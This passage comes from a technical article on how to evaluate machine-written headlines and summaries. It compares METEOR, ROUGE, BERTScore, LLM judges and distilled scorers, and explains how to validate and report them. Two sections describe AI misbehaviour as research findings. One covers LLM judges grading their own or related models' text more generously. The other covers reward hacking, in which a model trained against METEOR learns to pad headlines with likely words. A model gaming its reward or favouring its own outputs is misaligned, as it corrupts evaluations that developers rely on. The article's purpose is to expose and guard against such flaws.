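ROUGE-L also ranked systems trained on the datasets' own references above the prompted LLMs, but the annotators disagreed. The fine-tuned Luxembourgish models had the same advantage on BLEU. ROUGE-L was more useful for comparing the prompted LLMs with one another, where a lead of more than 0.05 usually went with better ratings.

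A developer can check for this fault by mixing the unlabelled references in with the candidates and having people grade them all. If a typical reference gets lower grades than a typical candidate, a low METEOR score against those references means little. CNN/DailyMail fails a version of this check. *References Matter* scored the dataset's original references against ten newly written summaries per article, and word-overlap metrics placed them below nearly every system's output.

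### Adding a score that needs no reference

Gigant and colleagues propose mixing a reference-based metric with a score that looks only at the article. Their score gives each word or short phrase in the article a weight:

W = tanh(w / r)

Here w is high for a term that is frequent in this article and rare in others, and r is the term's rank by importance among the article's terms. The function tanh turns any positive number into one between 0 and 1. The most important term has a weight of 0.995 if its w is 3, and the tenth has a weight of 0.10 if its w is 1. The summary's score is the total weight of the terms it contains, divided by the total for the whole article and then reduced if the summary is long.

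In one test, they replaced more and more references with three random sentences from the source. This weakened ROUGE-1's agreement with human relevance ratings, and mixing in the new score made it more robust. The table gives system-level Spearman correlations with relevance ratings with the references intact. ArXiv contains scientific papers and GovReport contains government reports. The LLM judge is Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024.

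| Score | SummEval | ArXiv | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| New score | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE-1 and new score | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| BERTScore and new score | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| LLM judge | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| LLM judge and BERTScore | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Mixing greatly helped BERTScore where it was weak but lowered its correlation on GovReport, where it was already strong. The two sets of long documents have only 12 systems and 18 documents each, so small differences there mean little. The researchers didn't test METEOR.

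The new score is more useful for finding out which scorer is wrong when it is kept separate, because averaging it with other scores hides the disagreement. If a headline matches few words of the reference but contains the article's most important terms, the reference probably stressed something else. But the new score can't detect a reversed meaning, since "Council rejects new tram line to airport" contains the right terms even if the council approved the line. It also gives a low score to a headline that rewords the article.

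### When the judge rewards length or position

LLM judges also have faults, and a bias toward longer text is the easiest to test for. Zarei and colleagues at first found that judges strongly preferred longer summaries. That preference is not all bias, because the extra words could carry another fact. The weaker preference that remained after they controlled for length is harder to defend, because a difference of about one word rarely adds information.

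Asking a model for a certain length is not enough to control for length. Zarei and colleagues requested summaries a tenth as long as the article. The share of first drafts within 10% of that target was 60% for GPT-OSS-120b, 50% for Qwen3, 20% for Kimi K2 and 7% for GLM-4.5-Air, whose typical draft was less than a quarter of the requested length. They therefore had a program count the words, tell the model how far off it was and ask for a rewrite until the summary fitted. This worked for all but four of 800 summaries. Rewriting can change the content, so a developer who shortens a headline to test a judge should check that the main fact is still there.

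The order in which a judge sees two summaries affects some criteria much more than others. Even with an "equal" option and written reflection on each summary, judges' verdicts changed with the order in a median of 43% of pairs for informativeness, 15% for consistency with the article, 10% for coherence and 4% for fluency. The low figures for coherence and fluency partly reflect how often judges called the two summaries equal in both orders. Informativeness is the criterion closest to choosing the right point for a headline, so unstable verdicts on it are a serious weakness.

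When the judges gave a single overall preference, adding the "equal" option increased the disagreement between orders in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, disagreement rose from 53% to 70%. The model almost never chose "equal", but changing the prompt had altered its other answers.

Verdicts that stay the same when the summaries are reordered are at least consistent with one another. Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and found them in at most 1.7% of the groups of three summaries with stable verdicts. But in the worst case only 117 of 800 groups had stable verdicts. A developer should set aside pairs with unstable verdicts before counting any disagreement as the metric's error, and should report how many pairs remain.

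### Machine-written and human-written summaries

A judge that prefers machine prose will often disagree with METEOR, because METEOR compares each text with a human-written reference. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, collected 6,744 machine summaries and more than 94,000 judgments from nine LLMs. The judges had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, if an outside estimate of GPT-4o mini's size is right. Each judge saw an article with its human summary and a machine summary, in both orders, and chose the better summary.

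To limit the effect of length, the researchers kept only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words and asked the models for summaries of about 100 words. That left 286 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 276 from WikiSum. They measured the overlap between the human and machine summaries as the average of two BLEU and two ROUGE scores. Ordinary machine summaries stayed below 0.55, so the researchers got higher overlap by having models rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases.

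The judges chose a machine summary more often when it overlapped less with the human one. This held for every judge except the smallest, Gemma 3 1B. The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. As the two texts became more alike, the judges' choices depended more on the order of the summaries. The larger models tended to pick the last summary and the smaller ones the first.

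Part of the trend has to occur whatever the judges prefer, because any preference between two summaries fades as they overlap more and become nearly identical. The trend therefore shows that a reference-based metric would give its lowest scores to many of the texts these judges chose most often, but it doesn't show which scorer is right.

Fang and colleagues interpret the result as a bias towards the style of LLMs. One reason to believe this is that the judges also chose summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, which is unlikely to write better than a competent person. The preference also appeared in judges with opposite position biases, so the order of the summaries can't explain it.

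The judges may instead have been right. About half the articles come from CNN/DailyMail, and annotators in the 2023 benchmark gave that dataset's references 3.20 for coherence, while most of the LLMs that could follow instructions got around 4. Even a small model might write a better summary than such a reference, and departing from a poor reference may improve a summary. The rephrased summaries are also weak evidence that the judges weren't choosing on style alone. They had the human summary's content in a machine's wording, yet one judge, Mistral 7B, chose the machine's version less than a quarter of the time when overlap was above 0.5. The evidence is weak because the instruction to keep long phrases left little room for a machine's style.

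The study can't decide between the two explanations, since it has no human ratings and only one human summary per article. Length may also reveal which text is the machine's. The researchers asked for 100 words but don't describe checking the length of the results, and Zarei and colleagues found that much larger models often miss such targets. Having people choose between the same pairs, without knowing who wrote what, would settle the question. If they split about evenly and the judge's errors were random, it would wrongly pick the machine's text about as often as it wrongly picked the person's. Thirty errors in favour of the machine and five in favour of the person, for example, would point to bias.

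### What stronger judges do

Larger and newer judges behave differently on other datasets. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared one human summary for each source with summaries by five LLMs: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, videos of research talks and EU laws in 24 languages. Crowd workers ranked the six summaries for 1,820 sources. The same five LLMs then judged the summaries for 11,499 sources, and the researchers excluded each model's verdicts on its own summaries.

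Crowd workers preferred the human summary to each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, and LLM judges preferred it in 70% to 95%. Both groups favoured the human summaries for informativeness and faithfulness. Models did better on coherence and conciseness, where several matched or slightly exceeded the human writers.

These judges clearly don't prefer machine text regardless of quality. They are hard to compare with the small judges, though, because the two groups judged different human summaries. Editors, journalists and EU officials wrote many of the summaries in the 2026 study, and those summaries are probably better than the website highlights in CNN/DailyMail. A fair test would give the strong judges the same pairs that Fang and colleagues used.

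The judges' rankings of the six summaries for a source also matched the crowd workers' fairly well, with average taus of 0.61 to 0.78 across judges and criteria. On informativeness, they agreed with the human majority on 79% to 84% of pairs. A judge that always put the human-written summary first and ordered the other five at random would reach 67% at most, so the judges also ordered the other five better than chance.

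However, the crowd workers had been selected for agreement. Only 167 of 787 applicants passed a test that required agreeing with an expert, and the researchers later dropped workers who diverged from the rest. Other readers may differ much more. When Zhang and colleagues had six freelancers choose between human and GPT-3 summaries of similar length, their agreement on which was better overall was close to chance (an alpha of 0.07). Individual freelancers had stable preferences, and one who wrote heavily reworded summaries still preferred the model's more literal ones 57% of the time. When readers' preferences differ like this, a metric and a judge can disagree without either being wrong.

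Liu and colleagues also found that checking summaries against only the source document can be unfair to human writers. They scored the summaries this way with four automatic fact-checkers, all running on GPT-5.4. On the news reports about scientific papers, the human texts scored 0.689 and the models' texts averaged 0.741. Once the checkers could also search the web, the human texts recovered to about the level they reached on the other datasets, because journalists had added true background that the papers didn't contain. A source-based judge may mark down a headline for the same reason, for instance if it names a mayor whom the article identifies only by title.

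### Text from the judge's own model

Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) found in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* that scorers built on language models gave inflated scores to text from the same model, especially when they had no reference. Later work suggests that much of this apparent self-preference reflects uncertainty.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier experiments, including one on CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries, and added a control. A judge that votes for its own answer over a better one may favour itself, or it may be unable to tell good answers from bad. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor answer from another model and measured how often the judge voted for that. They counted only the difference between the two voting rates as self-preference.

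On a set of general instructions, the small model Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning on average, but only 4.9 percentage points remained after subtracting the control. Across all the experiments, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, and most of the judges were older models.

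Zarei and colleagues found no self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, the only model in their study that both wrote and judged summaries. Its win rate for its own summaries was within 1.5 points of the rate that the other three judges gave it. Judges differed far more on Qwen3's summaries, which GPT-4o mini rated 13 to 16 points above the other judges' average and GPT-OSS-120b rated 10 to 15 points below.

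The results for stronger judges are less reassuring. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also averaged the grades with each model's verdicts on its own summaries included. This reduced the human summaries' lead in all 20 combinations of model and criterion. On faithfulness, their lead over Claude Opus 4.6's summaries fell from 0.49 to 0.26 points on the five-point scale. Claude supplied one of the five grades in that average, so its grade must have been about 1.15 points (5 × 0.23) more favourable to its own summaries than the average of the other four judges.

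Each of the five models evidently graded its own summaries more generously than the other models did, perhaps because it writes the kind of summary that it also grades highly. General leniency can't explain the pattern, because five judges can't all be more lenient than one another. The human summaries still led on informativeness and faithfulness, and the order reversed only for GPT-5.4's coherence and conciseness and for Gemini's coherence.

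*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that, among newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rated their own text higher than other models' text by raw averages of 0.86 and 0.51 points, while Grok 4.3 rated its own text 0.67 points lower. These raw gaps mix bias with real differences in quality, and the study reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared once it controlled for quality.

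Excluding the model that wrote a text from judging it may not be enough. Research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has found that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. If a judge and a metric disagree mainly on one system's headlines, and that system uses a model from the judge's developer, the simplest check is to regrade those headlines with a judge from another developer.

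## Choosing a metric and checking it

The choice of metric depends on what the score will be used to decide. A scorer that can compare two systems over a thousand articles may be useless for deciding whether to publish one headline. A team can use METEOR, BERTScore, an LLM judge or a distilled scorer, which is a small model trained to reproduce a large judge's grades. Distilled scorers are the newest, and their published results are easy to misread.

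### OmniScore, a family of distilled scorers

Alam and colleagues released OmniScore in April 2026. GPT-4.1 graded 563,539 texts in 107 languages from 1 to 5 on informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness, and the researchers trained 16 small models to predict those grades. Each model turns its input into a single list of numbers and computes four grades from it:

grade = 1 + 4σ(x)

Here x is the model's raw output for one criterion, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Every reply therefore yields a grade between 1 and 5.

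The test set has 8,617 human-graded texts in six languages. The main measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between a scorer's grade and the human one. The table compares mxbai-large, the best OmniScore model overall, with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a fast and cheap LLM that graded the same texts from a prompt. The last column shows the error of a scorer that always answers 5, calculated from the paper's averages. Because no grade can exceed 5, this error is exactly 5 minus the average human grade.

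| Texts | Average human grade | mxbai-large | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Always answering 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 4.41 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Summaries | 4.25 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Answers to questions | 4.40 | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| Translations | 4.39 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Paraphrases | 3.84 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 1.16 |

On headlines, always answering 5 does slightly better than mxbai-large, which itself appears to be well ahead of Gemini. Always answering 5 also beats mxbai-large on every other kind of text except paraphrases. The low error on headlines shows that the distilled scorer has learned that headlines usually get high grades, not that it can tell a good headline from a poor one. A correlation with the human grades would test whether it can, but the paper's results tables don't include one.

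Gemini may still rank headlines well despite its larger error, since a consistently harsh judge can put them in the right order. Alam and colleagues conclude that frontier LLMs struggle with this kind of grading, but the only two they tested are from Google's lightweight Flash line.

The paper's text gives the headline average as 4.11, but its tables give 4.41. If 4.11 were right, always answering 5 would have an error of 0.89. The tables are more believable, since two of them agree and both break the average down by criterion.

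The distilled scorer's poor result on summaries probably comes from its teacher, GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 gave the training summaries an average of 1.62 for informativeness, while people gave the test summaries 4.24, although both sets come from the same collection of BBC articles. GPT-4.1's prompt assigns the lowest grade to summaries that miss almost all the key points, which is a harsh standard for a text of a sentence or two. A scorer whose averages matched GPT-4.1's on all four criteria would have an error of at least 1.00, close to mxbai-large's 1.09.

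The headline labels have their own problems. GPT-4.1 was instructed that it had no source and should judge faithfulness from general knowledge, but the message that followed included the article. The definition of informativeness seems to come from a prompt for grading answers to questions, and its top score is for "excellent, practical detail". A scorer trained on these labels may well give higher scores to headlines that are too long.

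The clearest advantages over Gemini are speed and cost. For 1,000 texts, mxbai-large took 3.2 seconds and cost 3 cents, while Gemini took 312 seconds and cost 35 cents. Ettin-32M, a much smaller model in the family, took 0.3 seconds and cost 1 cent. The savings hardly matter for a test of 10,000 headlines, which would cost $3.50 with Gemini, but they matter a great deal for training, which can need millions of scores. Input limits can also matter, since mxbai-large accepts about 1,000 tokens, too few for a long article, while the Ettin models accept about 8,000.

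### Ranking systems

A developer choosing which system to deploy averages scores over many articles, so scoring errors on single headlines matter little unless they favour one system. METEOR and BERTScore can work well for this when the references are good and the systems are of the same kind and produce text of similar length. They mislead when one system was trained on the publisher's own headlines and another was only prompted, as with the Luxembourgish models.

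An LLM judge is better for comparing different kinds of systems. It should come from a company that built none of the competing systems, and it should be shown each pair of outputs in both orders. A distilled scorer such as OmniScore can grade every output of every system in seconds, but Alam and colleagues did not test whether it ranks systems correctly.

METEOR is typically misused in tables that report averages to three decimal places with the highest in bold. Without a confidence interval and the average length of each system's headlines, readers can't rule out that a lead of 0.01 comes from chance or a few extra words.

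### Catching a regression between versions

A regression is a change that makes a system worse. To catch one, a developer runs the old and new versions on the same articles, using a scorer that stays the same between runs. METEOR stays the same if its software version does, and BERTScore does if the encoder and library don't change. A distilled scorer has fixed weights, so it is equally repeatable. A commercial judge may change without notice, so the developer should have it grade the old outputs again alongside the new ones instead of reusing earlier grades.

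Developers can also use METEOR without human-written headlines, by scoring the new version's output against the old version's. A low score then marks a headline that has changed substantially. It doesn't show whether the change is an improvement, but developers can use it to choose which headlines to read or send to the judge.

Suppose METEOR falls by 0.01 on average over 500 articles, and the change per article has a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15/√500 = 0.0067, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.023 to a rise of 0.003. That isn't enough evidence to block a release. Even a clear fall may be due only to a change in the style instructions.

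Averages also hide rare, serious faults. Suppose the new version writes a false headline for 3% of stories and the old one for 1%. If each false headline loses four points on a five-point scale, the average grade drops by 0.08 points while the number of false headlines triples, so a developer who cares about false headlines should count them.

### Accepting or rejecting a single headline

A newsroom that wants to check each headline before publication usually has no reference, because it wouldn't need a new headline if an editor had already written one. It therefore can't use METEOR or BERTScore in their normal form. Using the article as the reference instead favours headlines that copy it.

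Even with a reference, a fixed cut-off such as "publish if BERTScore is above 0.85" misuses the metric. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether rewritten legal sentences keep their meaning, found that BERTScore was higher than the human rating on 82% of test items. A small model trained on human ratings of that task agreed best with people. A newsroom with enough rated headlines might do better to train such a model than to adopt a general-purpose scorer.

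A judge that sees the source article is the natural choice, though it works better as a filter for human review than as the final decision. In the test by Kumar and colleagues, such a judge flagged 84% of faulty summary sentences and 31% of correct ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 headlines were false, the judge would catch 42 of them and miss 8, but it would also flag about 295 sound headlines, so only about one flagged headline in eight would be false. An editor who read the 337 flagged headlines and removed the false ones would cut the share of false headlines from 5% to under 1%. Rejecting all the flagged headlines automatically would discard nearly a third of the good ones. Newer judges probably raise fewer false alarms, but the calculation is worth repeating with the error rates of the judge being used.

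Judges can also be too lenient. Junqueira and Moreira (2026), in *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, had four LLMs answer 50 questions in Portuguese from a supporting text, in one short sentence each. GPT-4o then graded the answers from 1 to 5. It gave an average of 4.93 for correctness, against 4.63 from human raters, and a 5 for clarity every time. One LLM answered that the text did not give a location, although the correct answer named the town of Mossoró, and GPT-4o gave it full marks on every criterion. Requiring the judge to quote its evidence might have exposed the error.

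A distilled scorer is least useful for this decision. OmniScore's best models scored within one point of the human grade on about 74% of all test texts, but a one-point error can turn a 3 into a 4.

### Supplying a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many headlines, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The model can learn to exploit faults in the scorer, a problem called reward hacking. A weakness that barely matters when comparing finished systems can therefore ruin a training run.

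METEOR's fault is easy to work out. With m matched words, a candidate of c words and a reference of r words, the 2005 formula simplifies, before the word-order penalty, to

F = 10m / (c + 9r)

The model doesn't know the reference when it writes. Adding a word that has a probability q of being in the reference raises the expected score whenever

(m + q) / (c + 1 + 9r) > m / (c + 9r)

which means whenever q is greater than F/10. For "Council approves tram line", F is 0.60, so any extra word with more than a 6% chance of appearing in the reference is worth adding. With ROUGE-1's F1, the threshold is half the score, or 36% for the same headline. A model trained on METEOR would learn to pad its headlines with likely words, and a hard length limit would only partly prevent it.

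BERTScore's F1 penalizes padding more, but it barely rewards the model for choosing "approves" over "rejects". An LLM judge can reward that choice, but it is slower and more expensive. At the rates Alam and colleagues measured, a million grades from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite would cost about $350 and take 87 hours if they ran one after another. A million from mxbai-large would cost about $30 and take under an hour.

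This is the strongest argument for distilled scorers, but a scorer that gives nearly every headline a 4.4 provides almost no training signal. Any real preferences it has come from its teacher, GPT-4.1, so a model trained on its scores would probably learn the same preferences, including one for extra detail.

The worst misuse is to train a model on a scorer and then report that scorer's average as proof of improvement. The average will almost certainly rise whether or not the headlines get better. The evaluation should use a different scorer, preferably from a different developer, and people should read some of the headlines during training and at the end.

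### Keep the old metrics, replace them or report both

Researchers disagree about what should happen to reference-based metrics now that LLM judges are common.

The best argument for keeping reference-based metrics is that anyone can reproduce the score. A METEOR score from 2015 can be recomputed today if the outputs, references and version are still available, while a commercial judge from 2023 may no longer exist. These metrics also make new results comparable with two decades of older ones, provided the references and software haven't changed, and their faults are well known and stable. *NLG Evaluation Metrics Beyond Correlation Analysis* (Nimah, Fang and colleagues, 2023) found that automatic metrics separated summarisation systems better than human ratings did, which is useful when human ratings are too noisy to separate similar systems. But consistent separation doesn't show that a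 metric ranks systems correctly, since a word count would also separate them consistently.

One reason to replace METEOR and BERTScore with LLM judges is that generated texts have become so good. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation: Past, Present, Future*, argues that comparing a generated text with a human one makes no sense if the generated text may be better. LLM judges need no reference and can assess accuracy and omissions directly. In Junqueira and Moreira's study, correlations with human ratings across four criteria ranged from −0.05 to 0.11 for METEOR and from −0.06 to 0.03 for BERTScore's F1, while the LLM judge reached 0.38 for completeness.

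The judge's figure for correctness was only 0.15, however, and all these figures are hard to interpret because the human raters agreed poorly and gave most answers high grades. Oliva and colleagues describe a broader comparison in which LLM judges agreed with people better than older metrics did, but the agreement was still low to moderate and varied a lot between methods. Reiter also warns that many researchers use judges without checking that they work for the task. The counts by Schmidtová and colleagues support this. Besides the 38.6% of papers that use a judge without any human evaluation, about one in seven of the others don't mention checking the judge's output, so nearly half show no sign of a check.

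Reporting both BERTScore and LLM judges' grades takes little extra work when reference texts exist, and gaps between the scores show which results to check. Across the 32 system configurations that Hyeon and colleagues tested on children's stories, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 and a Pearson correlation of 0.54. On a scale from 0 to 10, BERTScore ranged only from 8.02 to 9.08, while the judges' grades ranged from 3.30 to 9.39. The researchers kept both because BERTScore measures closeness to the book's real next page and the judges' grades measure how well the passage fits the story.

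A second scorer can help find errors that an LLM judge misses. The Mossoró answer was wrong and had a BERTScore of about 0.59. Junqueira and Moreira present that score as too high for a wrong answer, but it was unusually low, since the four systems averaged 0.78 to 0.81. Looking for answers with a high grade and a low BERTScore would have revealed the error that the judge missed.

Reporting both scores also lets a team emphasise whichever favours its system. Naming the deciding score in advance prevents that. The second score is only useful if someone reads the texts on which the two differ most.

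### Checking a scorer on 200 pairs

A metric's performance on other people's texts only weakly predicts its performance on a team's own. In Nagl and colleagues' study of German law, ROUGE's correlation with the LLM judge across individual answers was 0.69 on new exam cases, 0.52 on published cases and 0.25 on short questions.

Suppose a team wants to check METEOR and an LLM judge against readers' preferences. It takes 200 articles and, for each, two headlines from the systems it wants to compare. Three readers see each article with its two headlines in random order, without knowing which system wrote which, and the majority choice counts as the preferred headline. METEOR gives the preferred headline the higher score in 112 of the 200 pairs, and the LLM judge chooses it in 152.

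The success rates are 56% and 76%. For a success rate p over n pairs, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For METEOR this gives an interval of 49% to 63%. The interval includes 50%, the rate expected from a coin toss, so the test hasn't shown that METEOR beats chance. It hasn't shown that METEOR is useless either, because a true rate of 60% would also fit. If the true rate is 56%, the team would need about 540 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%. The judge's interval is 70% to 82%, so it clearly does better than chance.

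Both scorers saw the same pairs, so the team can also compare them pair by pair. The counts might be:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR right | 90 | 22 | 112 |
| METEOR wrong | 62 | 26 | 88 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

METEOR and the judge agree on 116 pairs, or 58%. They are both right on 90 of these and both wrong on 26, and a team that measured only agreement would miss these errors. They disagree on the other 84 pairs, and the judge is right on 62 of them, or 74%, with an interval of 64% to 83%. So the judge is more accurate than METEOR on this team's headlines.

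Two more comparisons help interpret the judge's 76%. The team can ask a second group of readers to choose between the same headlines. If their majority matches the first group's on 80% of pairs, the judge is nearly as good a substitute for the first group as another panel. The team should also test a trivial rule, such as always choosing the shorter headline. If that rule matches the first group's majority on 60% of pairs, METEOR's 56% has no practical value.

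The pairs used to choose the judge's prompt must be different from the pairs used to test it. If ten prompts each have a true success rate of 70% and make unrelated errors, the best of them will score about 75% on 200 pairs by luck. Prompts for the same judge tend to make similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but the best prompt's score would still be biased upward.

The choice of readers matters as much as the number of pairs. Narayanan recommends testing any panel of readers with the calculation used on SummEval's crowdworkers, which showed that their ratings hardly depended on which system wrote the summary. A panel can pass this test and still measure the wrong thing.

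The 200 pairs can be reused whenever the judge changes, even if the new model is supposed to be better. Among the Qwen2.5 judges that Narayanan tested, the 3-billion-parameter model agreed with the experts less than the 1.5-billion-parameter model (0.32 against 0.41).

Passing this test doesn't guarantee that a metric will be useful in practice. *Solving the Task but Not the Problem* (Braun, 2026) describes software that sorted a company's customer emails by topic and priority. In tests it was 90% accurate on topic and 85% on priority, and it was almost as accurate in daily use, but there was no clear evidence that staff handled emails faster. For headlines, the equivalent test is whether editors using the scorer publish fewer corrections or spend less time rewriting.

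### Validating on deliberately damaged references

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, March 2026) describes a substitute for teams that can't afford human ratings. An LLM rewrites each reference at six levels of damage, from a faithful paraphrase (level 0) to a fluent text with none of the original facts (level 5). The metric scores every version against the original, and a good metric's scores should fall as the damage increases.

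The table applies the idea to the tram headline, with versions invented for this example. The scores use METEOR's 2005 formula.

| Level | Kind of damage | Headline | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only reworded | New airport tram line wins council approval | 0.73 |
| 1 | A detail made less exact | Council approves new rail line to airport | 0.84 |
| 2 | Details left out | Council approves tram line | 0.56 |
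| 3 | A place swapped | Council approves new tram line to stadium | 0.86 |
| 4 | The outcome reversed | Council rejects new tram line to airport | 0.84 |
| 5 | No facts in common | Mayor opens swimming pool in northern suburb | 0.00 |

The rank correlation between METEOR and the intended order is only 0.17. METEOR ranks a false headline first and the faithful paraphrase fourth.

To test whether the method can replace human ratings, Eigler and colleagues evaluated 28 settings of seven metrics, including METEOR and BERTScore. They ranked the settings by how well they tracked the damage to the texts, ranked them again by how well they tracked human ratings, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

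Correlations were strong for short answers to questions, reaching 0.96 in Czech and Slovak. For news summaries, they depended on which LLM damaged the text. With worked examples in the prompt, the correlation was 0.83 for Qwen3 30B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. A team without human ratings cannot tell which of these results its own set-up resembles.

The method also ranked METEOR and BERTScore in the wrong order on the summaries. METEOR with its 2005 weights correlated with the human ratings at 0.69, and BERTScore with an English encoder at 0.63. On the damaged texts, BERTScore was ahead by 0.01 to 0.03 in all six runs. Such small gaps suggest that damaged references can't be used to choose between two fairly similar metrics.

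Even the human ratings in that test favour reference-based metrics. Raters counted how many of the reference's facts each summary contained, which is close to what METEOR's recall measures. Changing METEOR's weights to favour precision lowered its correlation with the ratings from 0.69 to 0.47. A metric that does well on those ratings can detect missing reference facts, but readers may not mind their absence.

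The biggest limitation for headlines is that the method treats the reference as perfect. All the test texts are versions of the reference, so none is a good headline about a different aspect of the story. The method also can't reveal a bad reference. The order of the levels is debatable for headlines, since leaving out a detail (level 2) may be good editing. Eigler and colleagues didn't test headlines. They warn against using the same LLM to damage and judge the texts, and accept that a new task may still need a small set of human ratings.

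Damaged references, like the simpler test of reversing one word in an accurate headline, are most useful for ruling scorers out. A scorer that passes still needs to be tested on real headlines.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a score for summaries or headlines:

- The decision that the score supports, and which scorer the team chose in advance to settle it.
- For METEOR, the version and weights. For BERTScore, the software's settings code and which of its three outputs the figure is.
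- Who wrote the references and how many there are for each article.
- For a judge, the exact model and date, the full prompt, the texts it read, the number of runs, the orders it saw and how many replies were unusable. For a distilled scorer, the model that supplied its training grades.
- The average length of each system's outputs.
- The scorer's success rate against people on the team's own texts, with its interval, the number of texts, who the readers were and how often they agreed with each other.
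- The result of a trivial rule on the same texts, such as choosing the shorter headline or always answering 5.
- How many of the largest disagreements someone read, and what caused them.
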